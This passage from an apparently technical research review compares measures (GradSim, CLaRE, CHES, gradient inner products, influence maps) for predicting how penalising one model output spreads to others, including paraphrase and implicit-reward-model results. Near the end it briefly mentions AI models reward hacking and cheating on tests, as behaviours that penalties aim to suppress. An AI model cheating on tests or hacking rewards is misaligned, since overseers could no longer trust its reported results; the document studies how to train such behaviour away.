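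GradSim may also use the wrong gradient. It takes the gradient for the edited fact's original answer, while the edit raises the probability of a new answer. It also includes all the parameters, although the edit changes only a few matrices and gradients for unchanged parameters don't affect the outcome. Baser and colleagues measured only the size of each change. By the first-order rule, a strongly negative inner product also means a large change, but in the opposite direction, and GradSim ranks such pairs as the least similar.

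In *PrivUn*, the experiment on email data described earlier, inner products of gradients predicted spread better than embeddings did. Because its updates were real penalties, *PrivUn* provides better evidence about penalties than the editing experiments do, although it covers only one model and one form of question. A fairer comparison would test inner products of gradients, cosines of gradients and CLaRE on the same penalties, applied to varied facts.

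### When wording matters more than meaning

Training can link outputs that a reader would consider unrelated, and fail to link outputs that mean the same thing.

Ren and Sutherland measured these links with an influence map. They trained a model on one type of answer at a time, tracked the log-probabilities of the other types, and put the results in a grid. This produced their finding, mentioned earlier, that training on one ChatGPT answer makes others more likely, whatever they mean. Nearly all of these runs rewarded the text, but a penalty should have the reverse effect, so penalising one model-written answer could suppress others that share only its style. Researchers can build the map without a theory about which similarity matters, but each column takes a training run, and they can learn little about individual answers from the averages.

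Gradients can also fail to match different answers to the same question. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its training data. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both the prompt and the answer in each pair. They checked whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original pair's gradient than with the gradients of four other pairs chosen for their similar wording.

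The gradients identified the original 99.3 per cent of the time. When the OLMo model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, this dropped to 21.8 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Using only selected parts of the gradient raised the figure to about 36 per cent, but Hinterleitner and colleagues had picked those parts for their accuracy on this same task.

Gradients may still depend on meaning. Half of the original answers were longer than 369 tokens, and a new answer to the same question could make quite different points, whereas the paraphrases followed the originals sentence by sentence and probably kept many of their words. Even so, the result suggests that a penalty on a fixed answer from a dataset may have no special effect on the answer the model would give. This is a concern for unlearning, where the penalised text often comes from a source other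 than the model.

The most striking evidence about wording comes from *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares two ways of learning to score answers from the same preference pairs. An explicit reward model computes a score from the embedding of the whole answer. An implicit reward model uses DPO's implicit reward, which is proportional to the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Its scores for new answers therefore also measure how far the effects of training spread to them.

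In a controlled test, each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Training preferred four answers that agreed and rejected four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2 per cent of the time.

Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the paraphrases systematically moved the wrong way. Although the penalty was on disagreement, new ways of disagreeing nearly always became more likely during training relative to new ways of agreeing.

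To explain this, Razin and colleagues looked at the part of the update that changes only the output matrix. Take token $a$ in an answer that someone observes and token $b$ in the answer used for training. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's predictions at the positions of $a$ and $b$. As in the earlier comparison of right and wrong solutions, the inner product of the two embeddings is multiplied by that of the two prediction errors, which works out as

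$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If the embeddings have a positive inner product, a penalty on $b$ pushes $a$ down when $\rho$ is positive and up when it is negative.

Suppose the model makes the same prediction at both positions, with a probability of 0.4 for "Yes", 0.3 for "Sure", and the rest spread thinly over many tokens. The last term is then about 0.25. For "Yes" and "Yes", $\rho$ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.45. For "Sure" and "Yes", it is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.45. For an unrelated token with almost no probability, it is about −0.15. Through this part of the update, penalising "Yes" raises "Sure" three times as strongly as the unrelated token. The synonym gains more because it was already a likely alternative, as in the squeezing effect.

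CHES leaves out this term because it sets every coefficient to 1. That may matter little when comparing long answers, where most pairs of tokens come from different contexts. It would be a poor approximation for short paraphrases, which use different words at the same point. Edit distance does depend on whether tokens match, but not on how likely they were or the contexts in which they appeared.

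The reversal did not occur in every setting. The researchers also trained six models on UltraFeedback and tested them on new pairs, including versions whose answers GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. They trained a second set of models on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
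|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics answers, worded differently | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On paraphrased and translated chat answers, the implicit models were right more often than chance. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rewordings of rejected answers lose probability faster than rewordings of preferred ones. Long answers probably share many words with their paraphrases, while the short answers in the controlled test shared few. In mathematics, new wording lowered the implicit models' accuracy almost to chance. But they did better than the explicit models when the subject changed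 from chat to mathematics and code, so relying on tokens isn't always a disadvantage.

An explicit reward model can still help a penalty spread to paraphrases. If it also gives a low score to a reworded bad answer, reinforcement learning can penalise that answer whenever the language model produces it, even if the earlier penalties did not change its probability.

### What the tests cover

| Measure | Cost | Tested on | Result |
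|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | No model needed | Harm to preferred answers in DPO | Didn't identify the harmful pairs |
| Embedding after the last token | One forward pass per answer | Harm to preferred answers in DPO | Didn't identify the harmful pairs |
| CHES | One forward pass per answer | Harm to preferred answers in DPO | Ordered all five subsets correctly |
| GradSim | Forward and backward pass per fact; 32 GB to store for an 8B model | Knowledge edits | Rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 in Baser and colleagues' test |
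| CLaRE | Part of a forward pass per fact; 16 KB to store | Knowledge edits | Rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 in the same test |
| Inner product of gradients | Forward and backward pass per item | Unlearning of personal details | Correlation of 0.73 with gradient ascent and 0.55 with NPO |
| Influence map | A training run for each type of answer | Mostly supervised training | Measures spread directly |
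| Behavioural similarity | A judge's rating for each pair | Not tested as a predictor | Unknown |

None of these experiments tested behavioural similarity as a predictor. To test it, researchers would need to have a judge rate how alike many pairs of outputs are in what they do, penalise one output from each pair, and compare the ratings with the change in the other output's log-probability. The studies of toxicity and reward hacking described earlier compared whole groups of prompts before and after training. RippleBench used distances between text embeddings, which reflect a shared topic more than shared behaviour.

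The gap matters most for behaviours that can take many forms, such as cheating on tests in different programming languages or misusing different tools. The existing evidence is mixed. Penalising toxic English text greatly reduced toxicity in languages that share almost none of its words, but the controlled test of agreement and disagreement found that answers with the same meaning could move in the opposite direction. A useful experiment would compare pairs of outputs with similar behaviour to pairs with different behaviour, matched for shared wording, length and starting probability. If the penalty still had a stronger effect on outputs with similar behaviour, then behavioural similarity would help predict the spread in a way that these measures, which are easier to compute, do not.
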